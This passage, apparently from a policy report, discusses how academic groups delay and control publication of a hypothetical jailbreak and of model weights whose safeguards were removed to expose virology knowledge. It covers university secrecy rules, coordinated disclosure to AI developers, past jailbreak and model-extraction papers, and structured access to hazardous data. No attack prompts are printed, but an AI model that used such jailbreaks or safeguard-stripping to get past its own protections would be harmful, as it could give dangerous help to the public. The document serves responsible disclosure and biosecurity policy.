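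Carnegie Mellon's policy focuses more on the length of the delay. A company that sponsors research in a department may request up to six months to protect inventions, or require 30 days to remove its own confidential information. The sponsor's delays of 45 and 120 days are probably allowed, but the policy doesn't mention time to fix a security flaw. The rules are stricter for students, who should not work under a contract that delays publication of results they need for academic credit, except for the 30-day check. A 45-day hold could therefore exclude the three doctoral students but not the professor.

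Whether the professor's nine-month hold makes the project restricted research at Carnegie Mellon depends on the word "requires" in the policy. The professor could argue that the research doesn't require a delay because nobody is forcing the group to wait, but that argument is weak from someone who has just told colleagues that early publication would be dangerous. The award form also supports treating the project as restricted, because it treats every reason for withholding alike. The policy does not specify when the six months begin. Counting from a finished manuscript makes more sense than counting from the discovery, which would make many ordinary papers restricted research. The University of Toronto does specify a starting point for sponsors' reviews, which is the day the sponsor receives the manuscript. It normally allows 90 days and never more than six months.

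Under Carnegie Mellon's policy, a group that publishes finding B's score and method but permanently withholds the weights can reasonably claim to have published its results. The policy's definitions of classified and proprietary research mention limits on both results and the "data needed to verify results", while its definition of restricted research mentions only results. If the weights did count as "research results", withholding them permanently would exceed the six-month limit, and the project would be barred from the department even if the paper came out immediately.

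Stanford's third test could still apply to an author who acts alone, because it doesn't mention sponsors. If the professor lets one American student use finding B's weights but keeps them from the rest of the group, the others may be unable to take part fully in the work, and the weights would then look like the confidential data the test describes. A group at Stanford can probably withhold a file from outsiders more easily than from some of its own members.

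### Theses, academic credit and promotion

Doctoral students are the hardest to accommodate when a finding is withheld, because they have to show their work to graduate. Stanford does not award degrees for secret theses, and students there should not begin a thesis if there is a substantial possibility, when the topic is set, that it will be secret. Finding A causes little trouble under this rule because the student can publish the prompts once the developer has patched the model. With finding B, a professor who asks a student to strip a model's safeguards and test it on virology knows from the start that some of the output will stay private, so the thesis has to make sense without that output.

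Carnegie Mellon University gives no academic credit for research that is unavailable for public review or can't be freely shared, and it requires the professor to warn students of this in writing before they start. If the hazard appears halfway through the project, the professor couldn't have given that warning in time. Work can earn credit once it becomes public, which may help a second-year student but not someone who has to submit this spring.

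MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation* tells students that a thesis should contain only findings they can share publicly. But under MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication*, a student who finishes a thesis and fears that it will endanger "the author or other individuals" can ask for a hold on its publication. The student must first try to rewrite the thesis without the problematic material. If that isn't possible, the director of the graduate programme makes a recommendation to the vice chancellor, who can hold the thesis for up to 90 days. The 90 days start a month after classes end, so the thesis can stay private for about four months in all. MIT's *Thesis Hold Request Form* (2026) sends requests for longer holds to the vice president for research, who can also extend an existing hold for good reason. MIT reports the number of extensions to a faculty committee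 each year.

The wording covers strangers whom a jailbreak might harm, though the drafters were probably thinking of people who could be identified from a thesis. The 90 days would suit a thesis on finding A, but finding B's weights will be no safer by then, so the student would have to leave them out.

Other institutions set different limits. Toronto delays a thesis only if its graduate school's rules permit it. At WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, a dean reviews requests for embargoes of more than five years case by case. A sponsor there can have up to 180 days to work with the student and adviser on removing confidential passages. Louisville accepts restricted projects but forbids students to include that research in coursework or a thesis.

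Withheld work can also count for nothing in a promotion case. Stanford counts work only if the entire Advisory Board, which considers appointments and promotions, can examine it, so a professor could perhaps show the board finding B in private. Carnegie Mellon excludes anything not available for public review, so a private showing would not help there.

A tenured professor can manage with work that earns no credit, but a student who spends a year building virology questions that nobody outside the group may read has much less to show an employer. The professor should give every student work they can publish in full, and should do the hazardous parts personally or assign them to permanent staff.

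MIT and Harvard also have general rules against singling out foreign students for restrictions. Stanford University's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* bars accepting export-controlled information if the resulting limits on access would disadvantage a foreign member of the group. If the withheld weights ever needed an export licence, keeping the two foreign students away from them might satisfy the government but break the university's rules. The group would have to get the licence or stop using the weights.

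### MIT's argument for openness

The MIT committee wrote its 2002 report soon after the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters, when federal agencies were tightening their control of research. The committee considered whether to allow classified work on campus and concluded that MIT could best serve the country by keeping its campus open.

Much of the committee's argument concerned how secret work would affect people who had no part in it. Clearances would divide the campus into those who had them and those who didn't. Department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff. The government might classify a student's thesis halfway through because it touched on a professor's secret research, and officials might insist on reviewing an unclassified paper because one of its authors did classified work. The committee thought that only public service could justify these effects.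 It rejected funding, a professor's career and even scientific progress as reasons, because people could pursue them in other ways.

Most of these costs come from clearances and guarded rooms, so a group that locks away one folder would avoid them. But the committee also argued that other scientists have to be able to replicate or refute a result, so results published without their methods "do not in fact constitute science". That argument applies to any withholding, and by its standard a paper that gives finding B's score but omits the questions and the weights would hardly count as science.

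That goes too far, because a sceptical reader could retrain the public version of the model with the published method and test it on other virology questions. The result would not match the paper exactly, but it could still show that the paper was wrong. The committee's objection is much stronger if the group also leaves out the method.

The committee objected most firmly to the label "sensitive". Government officials had begun to ask for contracts that let them check results for sensitive information before publication. Nobody had defined the term, so in practice the contracting officer decided what it meant, and the university could face arbitrary demands. Classification at least came with written rules and known obligations. MIT had refused the clause in every contract, and the committee wanted it to keep refusing.

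MIT had taken a similar position in 1984, when the Defense Department proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict publication of some findings. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that they would refuse to do sensitive but unclassified research on those terms.

A research group that calls its own finding "hazardous" is open to the same criticism. The word has no agreed legal definition, and a professor could use it to keep rivals from checking a weak result. The criticism also applies to MIT's policy, which allows exceptions for "sensitive areas of technology" without defining them. A signed record of who might misuse the material, and how, answers part of the criticism because someone else can later test the reasoning. The university can't do that if all it has is a contracting officer's opinion that something is sensitive.

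### The case for allowing classified work

Critics reply that these policies keep universities out of work the public needs. The MIT committee partly agreed. It accepted that universities are good places to develop new fields, that allowing classified research on campus would certainly involve more faculty and students in it, and that secret programmes often get worse without scrutiny from qualified outsiders.

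*Reinstate Classified Research at Stanford*, an opinion piece in the student publication the Stanford Review, makes the case more forcefully. It argues that rival countries exploit American openness and will keep using their own universities to develop military technology. It says a university could fill the gap left by technology companies, which have shunned defence work, and start-ups, which want to grow faster than government contracts allow. The piece accepts that secret projects would attract spies, but argues that separate, closed laboratories would protect sensitive technology, including AI chips, better than an open building does. It also appeals to academic freedom, since a ban stops a professor who wants to do classified work for patriotic reasons.

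Academic freedom is the strongest of these arguments, because a university that lets its professors choose their own topics needs a good reason to forbid one. The MIT committee's reason was that a professor's choice restricts other people, such as the student whose thesis becomes secret and the foreign colleague who can no longer enter the laboratory. The reply in the Stanford piece is that nobody would have to do classified work, but that doesn't help a student in a neighbouring project who never chose it. The piece's argument about closed laboratories is more convincing, but it is as good a reason to build them away from the departments as to end the ban.

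Lifting the ban on classified work would do little for the hypothetical group. Nobody has classified its findings, and if the government did classify finding B, the two foreign students would lose access and the professor could no longer decide when to publish. The critics have a stronger case if they object that the rules are too rigid. A professor at Carnegie Mellon who thinks a result needs nine months of secrecy can move the work out of the department, publish it too early or say nothing about the delay, and the last two are easier. A public safety exemption like Dartmouth's, extended to cover delays that researchers choose themselves, would give the professor a reason to ask first, and the university could keep its ban.

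## Telling the affected parties first and delaying publication

Delaying publication protects people only if somebody uses the time to make the finding less dangerous. The usual way to arrange this is coordinated disclosure, a method from software security in which a researcher tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed period. It suits finding A, because the developer can change the model, but does little for finding B.

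### What the researcher has to settle

The researcher has to decide whom to tell, what to send, how long to wait and what would justify publishing sooner. It also helps to decide at the start what to publish if nobody acts, because that choice is harder to make calmly after a company has ignored the warnings.

The first report should go to whoever can fix the problem, with enough detail for a stranger to reproduce it. PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, has a small security team of community members and paid developers. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team judges a report only after reading it and trying to reproduce the problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that since July the team had worked through more than 100 reports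 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A vague report is likely to end up among those.

Reports about AI need some extra details. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that a report needs to include the model's version, how the researcher accessed it (for example, through the company's website or another firm's product) and where the researcher was, since laws differ by location. Most forms collect only the model's name.

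A report to the developer should include only the dangerous material the developer needs. Researchers can black out the crucial steps in screenshots of a model's instructions for a weapon. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are illegal even to pass on, and only one of the 12 systems had instructions for handling them.

A leak or an attack should end the delay in publication. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that, before its October 2026 release, the PHP team reserved the right to publish early if details became public or if it saw signs of active exploitation. A research group can adopt the same two conditions.

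### Why software security waits about 90 days

In the 1990s, researchers who privately reported software flaws to companies often heard nothing back, so some posted full details online to force the companies to act. Companies complained that this helped criminals exploit the flaws before users could protect themselves. The compromise was to give companies a deadline before publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has taken reports since 1988, normally publishes after 45 days. After 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline.

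The 90-day deadline is a rule of thumb. It usually gives a company enough time to write a patch, test it and fit it into a release schedule, without letting a manager put the work off for long. In 2021 Project Zero began holding back technical details for another 30 days when a company met the deadline, so that users had time to install the patch.

The system works only if someone is responsible for the software, a repair is possible, and there is a way to deliver it. PHP met all three conditions in 2026. Researchers reported a working attack on 11 August, and the project released patches 71 days later, on 21 October.

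PHP also shows what happens without a deadline. A developer noticed signs of the same flaw in 2024, but nobody could find a practical attack. The team drew up several repairs, each with drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". In August 2026, outsiders who expected to publish sent reports proving that the attack worked. The team also had more staff by then, so the deadline doesn't fully explain its later progress.

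### Whether anyone can repair a jailbreak

Finding A meets the first and third conditions well. One company runs the model and can change it for every user at once. PHP's maintainers couldn't do that. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were still running outdated versions when the patches came out.

Whether the developer can make a lasting repair is less certain. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong approach. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers, and Barton-Cooper,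 a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several models.

Recent evidence partly supports each side. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had its new filter in place within 18 days of the June 2026 export order, but that some users then complained about restrictions on coding work. Developers can evidently block a known technique quickly if they accept blocking some legitimate use as well.

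A lasting repair is harder. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic defence went through more than 1,700 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The next month the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

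Delaying publication while a developer fixes a jailbreak protects more against unskilled attackers than skilled ones. Research by one of the two FAR.AI and MATS authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. If a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, blocking one hardly hinders a skilled attacker. People without that skill mostly copy what they find online, and they would gain most from the group's paper. The developer can block the prompts in the paper even if it can't remove the underlying weakness. For finding A, the delay has therefore served its main purpose once the prompts and simple variations on them stop working.

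### Why waiting does little for finding B

Finding B cannot be fixed, so its weights would be just as dangerous after a 90-day wait. Telling the original model's developer may at best improve the next release.

A delay could still help with the virology score. DNA synthesis companies might use the time to tighten their screening, and government biosecurity officials might want to warn others. The group should ask them what they would do with early notice and how long it would take, then set a publication date based on the answers. If they wouldn't do anything, waiting only postpones a useful public warning.

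### Academic disclosures since 2023

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. Before publishing, they told the companies whose hosted models they had attacked, but the paper gives no date for the notice. They left out very little and released their code, arguing that similar methods had already appeared and that any determined team would find this one. The companies blocked the published examples without solving the general problem.

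Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities followed the software convention much more closely. On 11 July 2023, they discovered that they could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. They described the method in full and blacked out personal details in their examples.

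In March 2024 an overlapping group published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which showed how to recover some of a hosted model's parameters. The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't, in case variants of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's permission before taking the parameters and deleted them afterward. At OpenAI's request, they left out the exact size of some of its models. OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response.

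A month later, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit most of 15 software flaws when given their public descriptions. The flaws were already known, so there was no software company to warn, but the researchers told OpenAI before posting the paper. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts, and they agreed to share the prompts only on request. Delaying publication could not have fixed the problem, because the agent was using a general programming ability that OpenAI wanted to keep.

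The affected parties listened to all these groups, but the groups were well connected and some of the authors worked at the companies concerned. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after reporting a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, using the address the company gives for safety problems. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper's essay with Gleave described the incident ten months later without revealing the technique.

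None of these cases shows how much misuse the delay prevented, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But groups have based the length of the delay on whether a specific fix existed. The training data flaw had one and was withheld for 90 days, while the Illinois prompts had none and stayed private.

### One jailbreak, many companies

The Carnegie Mellon jailbreaks carried over from one company's model to another's, so telling a single developer would have left the rest exposed. Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't normally pass on the reports they receive, so the researcher has to contact each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The forms in the survey had between seven and 53 fields.

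Fixing a serious jailbreak is worth a day's delay. The bigger drawback is that each recipient could leak the prompts. The group should test the prompts on the main hosted models and send them only to companies whose models fail. The other companies can get a general warning. The developer of an affected open-weight model needs a description of the weakness for its next release, but the working prompts are much less useful to it because it can't recall the copies people already have.

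The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also has an agreement for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. The research group can ask the first developer to use this agreement, but it should still contact the others itself because members may not always use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask them to do so and to publish how often they do.

### Silent companies and permanent secrecy

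According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no disclosure programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google's users could mark an answer as unsafe, but they had nowhere to explain how they had produced it and got no acknowledgement.

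Even the existing routes create problems for universities. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. It isn't clear that a participant could warn a second company about the same flaw. Such an agreement lets the developer block publication permanently, so it would probably take the prompts outside the export exclusion, and it could break the university's own limits on delay.

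A researcher who publishes details of a problem before the company fixes it can cause the harm that the programme is meant to prevent. This risk justifies a secrecy agreement that bans publication until the fix, or for a few months, but it doesn't justify silence about a problem the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements permanently cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

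Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closer to this. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. A professor should still set the publication date and not promise to wait for Anthropic's approval.

Companies may stay silent for legal reasons. The two authors suggest that a written record of a known danger could help someone sue a company for negligence. It's hard to know how often companies stay silent for this reason, and silence offers little protection when the person who sent the report has kept a dated copy.

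### Legal protection and a shared reporting system

Researchers also take a risk by testing at all, because deliberately seeking harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use. The company could close their accounts mid-project or threaten to sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal hacking law over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind companies, and a jailbreak that produces virology advice may not count as a security flaw.

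Researchers have therefore asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Good faith here means avoiding harm to real users, respecting privacy and giving the company a chance to fix the problem before publishing. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a 34-author paper calling for such protections. That paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, lists the lack of legal protection as one of three obstacles to fixing AI flaws, alongside a weak culture of reporting and too few places to report.

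One objection is that people could collect dangerous answers and call it research if anyone caught them. Requiring testers to report their findings promptly would deter some of this, though a company would often struggle to tell who was really doing research. A university group can show this more easily because it can name its project and institution before it starts testing.

FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues launched on 1 July 2026, addresses the shortage of places to report. A researcher answers at least six questions and chooses which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report. At launch it was a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations. It connects to a service run by the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts will review reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University.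 An enquiry from the center should be harder for a company to ignore than an email from a professor.

The form has suitable recipients already selected, and these can include public incident databases. A group reporting finding A should remove those databases from the list until the developer has patched the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the researcher publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models. CNAS would give the central role to government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other models, rate it and "authorize public disclosure".

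The clearinghouse suits universities better than a government process because its embargo would end on schedule whether or not anyone approved. Officials can compel attention, and they might have prevented the confusion over Fable 5 by testing the jailbreak properly first. But if researchers had to wait for authorisation, a delay meant as a courtesy to the developer would become a requirement to get permission to publish. The National Security Agency would again review research it has its own reasons to keep quiet, as it did with cryptography.

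### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A group needs to know roughly how severe a finding is before it can choose a sensible delay for publication. Until 2026, companies had no common scale for jailbreaks, and Anthropic and the government could not agree how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others.

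The scale adds up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different hacking tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets an overall rating of 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but can't lower. They might raise it if nobody expects a fix soon. Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

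The fourth property, ease of discovery, depends partly on the researcher. A jailbreak scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is public. The group can therefore rate finding A twice, once as confidential and once as published, to see how much publication would add. It should repeat both ratings shortly before publication, because the scores can change. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner can.

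The scale covers only hacking, so it doesn't help if finding A produces chemical weapons advice. A company that uses it also scores its own product. The rule against lowering the total doesn't prevent a company from scoring each property too generously at the start, which it may be tempted to do because companies like to advertise that their models withstand attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in detail and let an independent expert hear appeals.

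The companies have been slow to agree. In November, the Frontier Model Forum was still only proposing a rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The proposed system resembles the scale that software researchers use, on which the two PHP flaws scored 9.2 out of 10.

### How the PHP embargo broke

The PHP case also shows how a well-run disclosure can fail in its last two days. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on other people's servers. Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, reported the main one on 11 August 2026. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported related attacks later that month. The parties agreed to wait until 22 October to publish.

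At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. No technical details were public yet. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by one day. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), it didn't release the patches at once because the organisations that package PHP for users weren't ready. About five hours after the first leak, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

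Another security firm, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real while complaining that everyone was supposed to wait. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) says that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, and that they left out the stopgap that would have helped. System administrators were badly frightened and had poor instructions.

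Arghire reports that attackers tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. Someone may have disclosed the flaws earlier, or someone else may have found them independently. The second explanation is plausible because two teams had reported the same problem on the same day in August. Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so the two teams may have used similar tools, but criminals can use similar tools too.

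Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. Attackers did compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026) in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. It's hard to say how much of this the leak caused, because large-scale activity began shortly after the patches came out, and a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The first repair was also incomplete, and PHP had to issue another in November, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

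Someone disclosed another PHP flaw two days after the October patches, without waiting for a fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that PHP was only about to fix it on 19 November, nearly four weeks later.

A leak of finding A would probably do less harm than this, because its developer could block the prompts within days and would not have to wait for millions of servers to update. Rediscovery is more likely, though, since jailbreaks are easier to find than flaws deep inside PHP. Suppose other people find a particular jailbreak at a constant average rate of λ times a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it during a wait of t years is

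1 − e^(−λt)

At an average of one discovery a year, the chance of at least one during a 90-day wait is about 22%, and at four a year it is about 63%. Nobody knows the true rate for finding A, but these figures are a reason to press the developer for a patch within weeks and to treat 90 days as the outer limit.

### A timeline for finding A

Suppose the group confirms its jailbreak in early January 2027. It could then proceed as follows.

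| Date | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Records who could misuse the jailbreak, limits access to the prompts, tells the export control office, and sets 12 April as the publication date in writing |
| 12 January (day 0) | Reports to the developer and to every other company whose model failed, giving the publication date and declining any agreement that includes a veto |
| 19 January (day 7) | Tries personal contacts and the CERT Coordination Center if no human being has replied |
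| 26 February (day 45) | Retests the prompts and simple variations, and asks each company for the date of its fix |
| 29 March (day 76) | Retests, rates the severity again, and sends the companies the final draft so that they can correct errors |
| 12 April (day 90) | Publishes |

In January, the group should write a short, accurate notice that names the affected models and anything their customers can do until the patch is ready. If somebody leaks the jailbreak or starts using it before 12 April, the group publishes the notice the same day. The full paper can still wait for the patch.

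If the prompts no longer work on 12 April, the group can publish them with the paper. If a company is testing a fix and gives a firm date for it, the group might extend the wait once, to 12 May. The wait would then total 120 days, which neither Stanford's nor Carnegie Mellon's rules forbid when the author chooses the delay. A second extension would be a mistake, because a company that has missed two dates has no strong reason to meet a third, and the group's claim that it is free to publish would look unconvincing.

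The choice is harder if the company has ignored every message. The software convention is to publish everything, partly because users can then protect themselves by switching off the faulty program or working around the flaw. A chatbot's customers can't protect the strangers whom a jailbreak might hurt. The group should still publish on time, with the result, the name of the company and the date of every attempt to contact it. It should leave out the prompts and any description precise enough for an AI agent to rebuild them.

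The deadline becomes a weaker threat because the company can guess that the prompts will stay private. But the company will still have to explain to customers, reporters and officials why it ignored a warning for three months. Because the group no longer has a date for making the prompts public, it will have to decide who else may see them and check their export status before sharing them.

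## Publishing the paper and restricting access to the rest

When a group publishes a paper but withholds the prompts, questions or weights, other researchers will ask for them. Under structured access, a custodian holds these materials, checks who is asking and why, lets approved researchers use them on agreed terms, records what they do, and lifts the restrictions when they no longer serve a purpose. Biologists tried to set up such a system in a hurry in 2012 and failed.

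### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two laboratories worked out how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both studies.

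In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not order this. The journals' editors were willing to consider it if the government created a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details, but officials never found one that worked.

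Some of the obstacles were legal. Details cut from the papers would have lost the export exclusion, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. The Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed an export licence even to send his manuscript to Science, and he applied under protest. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents that federal agencies hold, so an agency acting as custodian might have had to release the details it was guarding. Classifying the details would have avoided that, but it would also have shut out most of the scientists the scheme was for, and the United States had little power to classify work done in Rotterdam.

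The practical obstacles were at least as serious. The people monitoring flu in poultry and patients had the best reason to see the mutations, and many of them worked in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. Nobody had agreed on who would vet their laboratories or how to stop one of them from forwarding a file. Some of the information was also already public, because Fouchier had described the main results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

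In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of flu experts favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody could build an access system quickly. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The board changed its position partly because the revised manuscripts explained the risks better, including that ferrets infected with Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Its original advice was also hard to defend, because without an access system it would have kept the details from everyone who monitored outbreaks.

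### AI-designed toxins and an outside custodian

A team led by Microsoft had more success with a paper about AI and proteins. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin. They produced thousands of versions with new sequences that software predicted would keep the original's shape and perhaps its effect. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences. According to a Microsoft podcast about the project, the redesigned versions got past the screening software at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

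The team told the people who could fix the problem and did not publicize it in the meantime. Wittmann recalls that the main screening tools had a patch within a week or two. The researchers then tested the tools on redesigned versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, the improved tools caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

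Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave contradictory advice. The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The researchers then offered the journal a system of controlled access, and Science published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025.

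The custodian is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. It holds three tiers of material, arranged by how much work each would save an attacker:

1. the redesigned protein sequences;
2. the same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening tools flagged;
3. the code that produces them.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says the authors compared each item with what someone could already do using public tools. This is the marginal risk test that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for open models, and it led the authors to publish a good deal of data that they had left out of a preprint in December 2024. Alexanian says biologists found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI, many of which included little data because their writers feared helping an attacker.

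Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure for getting access. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. Alexanian says the rules focus on what would disqualify someone, so a person with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should usually get access. The committee gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely.

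The scheme shows that a leading journal will accept controlled access. The announcement gives no figures for requests, approvals or refusals, so the scheme is not yet evidence that the committee can tell a good applicant from a bad one.

The team avoided several of the problems of 2012. IBBIS is not a federal agency, so the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. (A public university acting as its own custodian could face requests under state records laws, though many states exempt unpublished research.) The synthesis companies already had their patches, so no defender was waiting for the data, as flu monitors had been in 2012. The team could therefore take time over the access rules while the patches protected people. However, export controls could still apply to data held by a private custodian, and most of the toxins in the study were under such controls or raised similar concerns.

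### Giving people a copy or letting them use the original

IBBIS gives approved researchers the data itself. Once they have it, the nondisclosure agreement is the main protection, and a custodian may never find out that someone has broken it. The danger grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a probability p of leaking the file, and their behaviour is independent, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

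1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 39% with fifty. The 1% is only an illustration, but a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction, so a scheme that approves everyone with a university address will probably fail eventually.

A custodian can avoid handing out copies of a model by keeping it on its own machine and letting approved people send it questions. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what the operator of a hosted model can still do after granting access: watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut someone off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down. The operator loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

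*Know Your Scientist* (2026) applies the same idea to biological AI tools, borrowing from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. The operator verifies each user's identity and institution, screens what the tool produces, and watches over time for activity that doesn't match the user's stated research. The checks cover each other's weaknesses, since someone who passes the identity check may start misusing the tool months later, and a monitor who notices misuse can't trace it without knowing who the users are. A custodian who sends out a dataset can do only the identity check.

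Hosted access has drawbacks too. A user can copy dangerous answers, and the logs are useful only if someone who understands virology reads them. Some research requires the weights themselves, such as a study of which parts of a model hold its dangerous knowledge. Hosting also costs money for as long as the service runs, while most academic grants end after a few years. A professor who promises access "on request" has to maintain a secure server, screen applicants and answer emails long after the student who built the system has left.

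### Private and filtered tests

With a set of test questions, the custodian can keep the questions and test models that outsiders submit. SecureBio does roughly this with its biology tests, as in its assessment of GPT-5.5. The 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test are not on the open internet, which keeps them from people who want a virology guide and out of the text that companies use to train models. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested, so publishing a test eventually ruins it.

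When access to the questions is restricted, readers have to trust the test. If an answer key is wrong or a question is badly worded, only people with access can find out. Publishing a few harmless sample questions helps, as does reporting how often independent experts agreed on the answers, but neither lets a sceptic examine the questions on which the model and the virologists performed differently.

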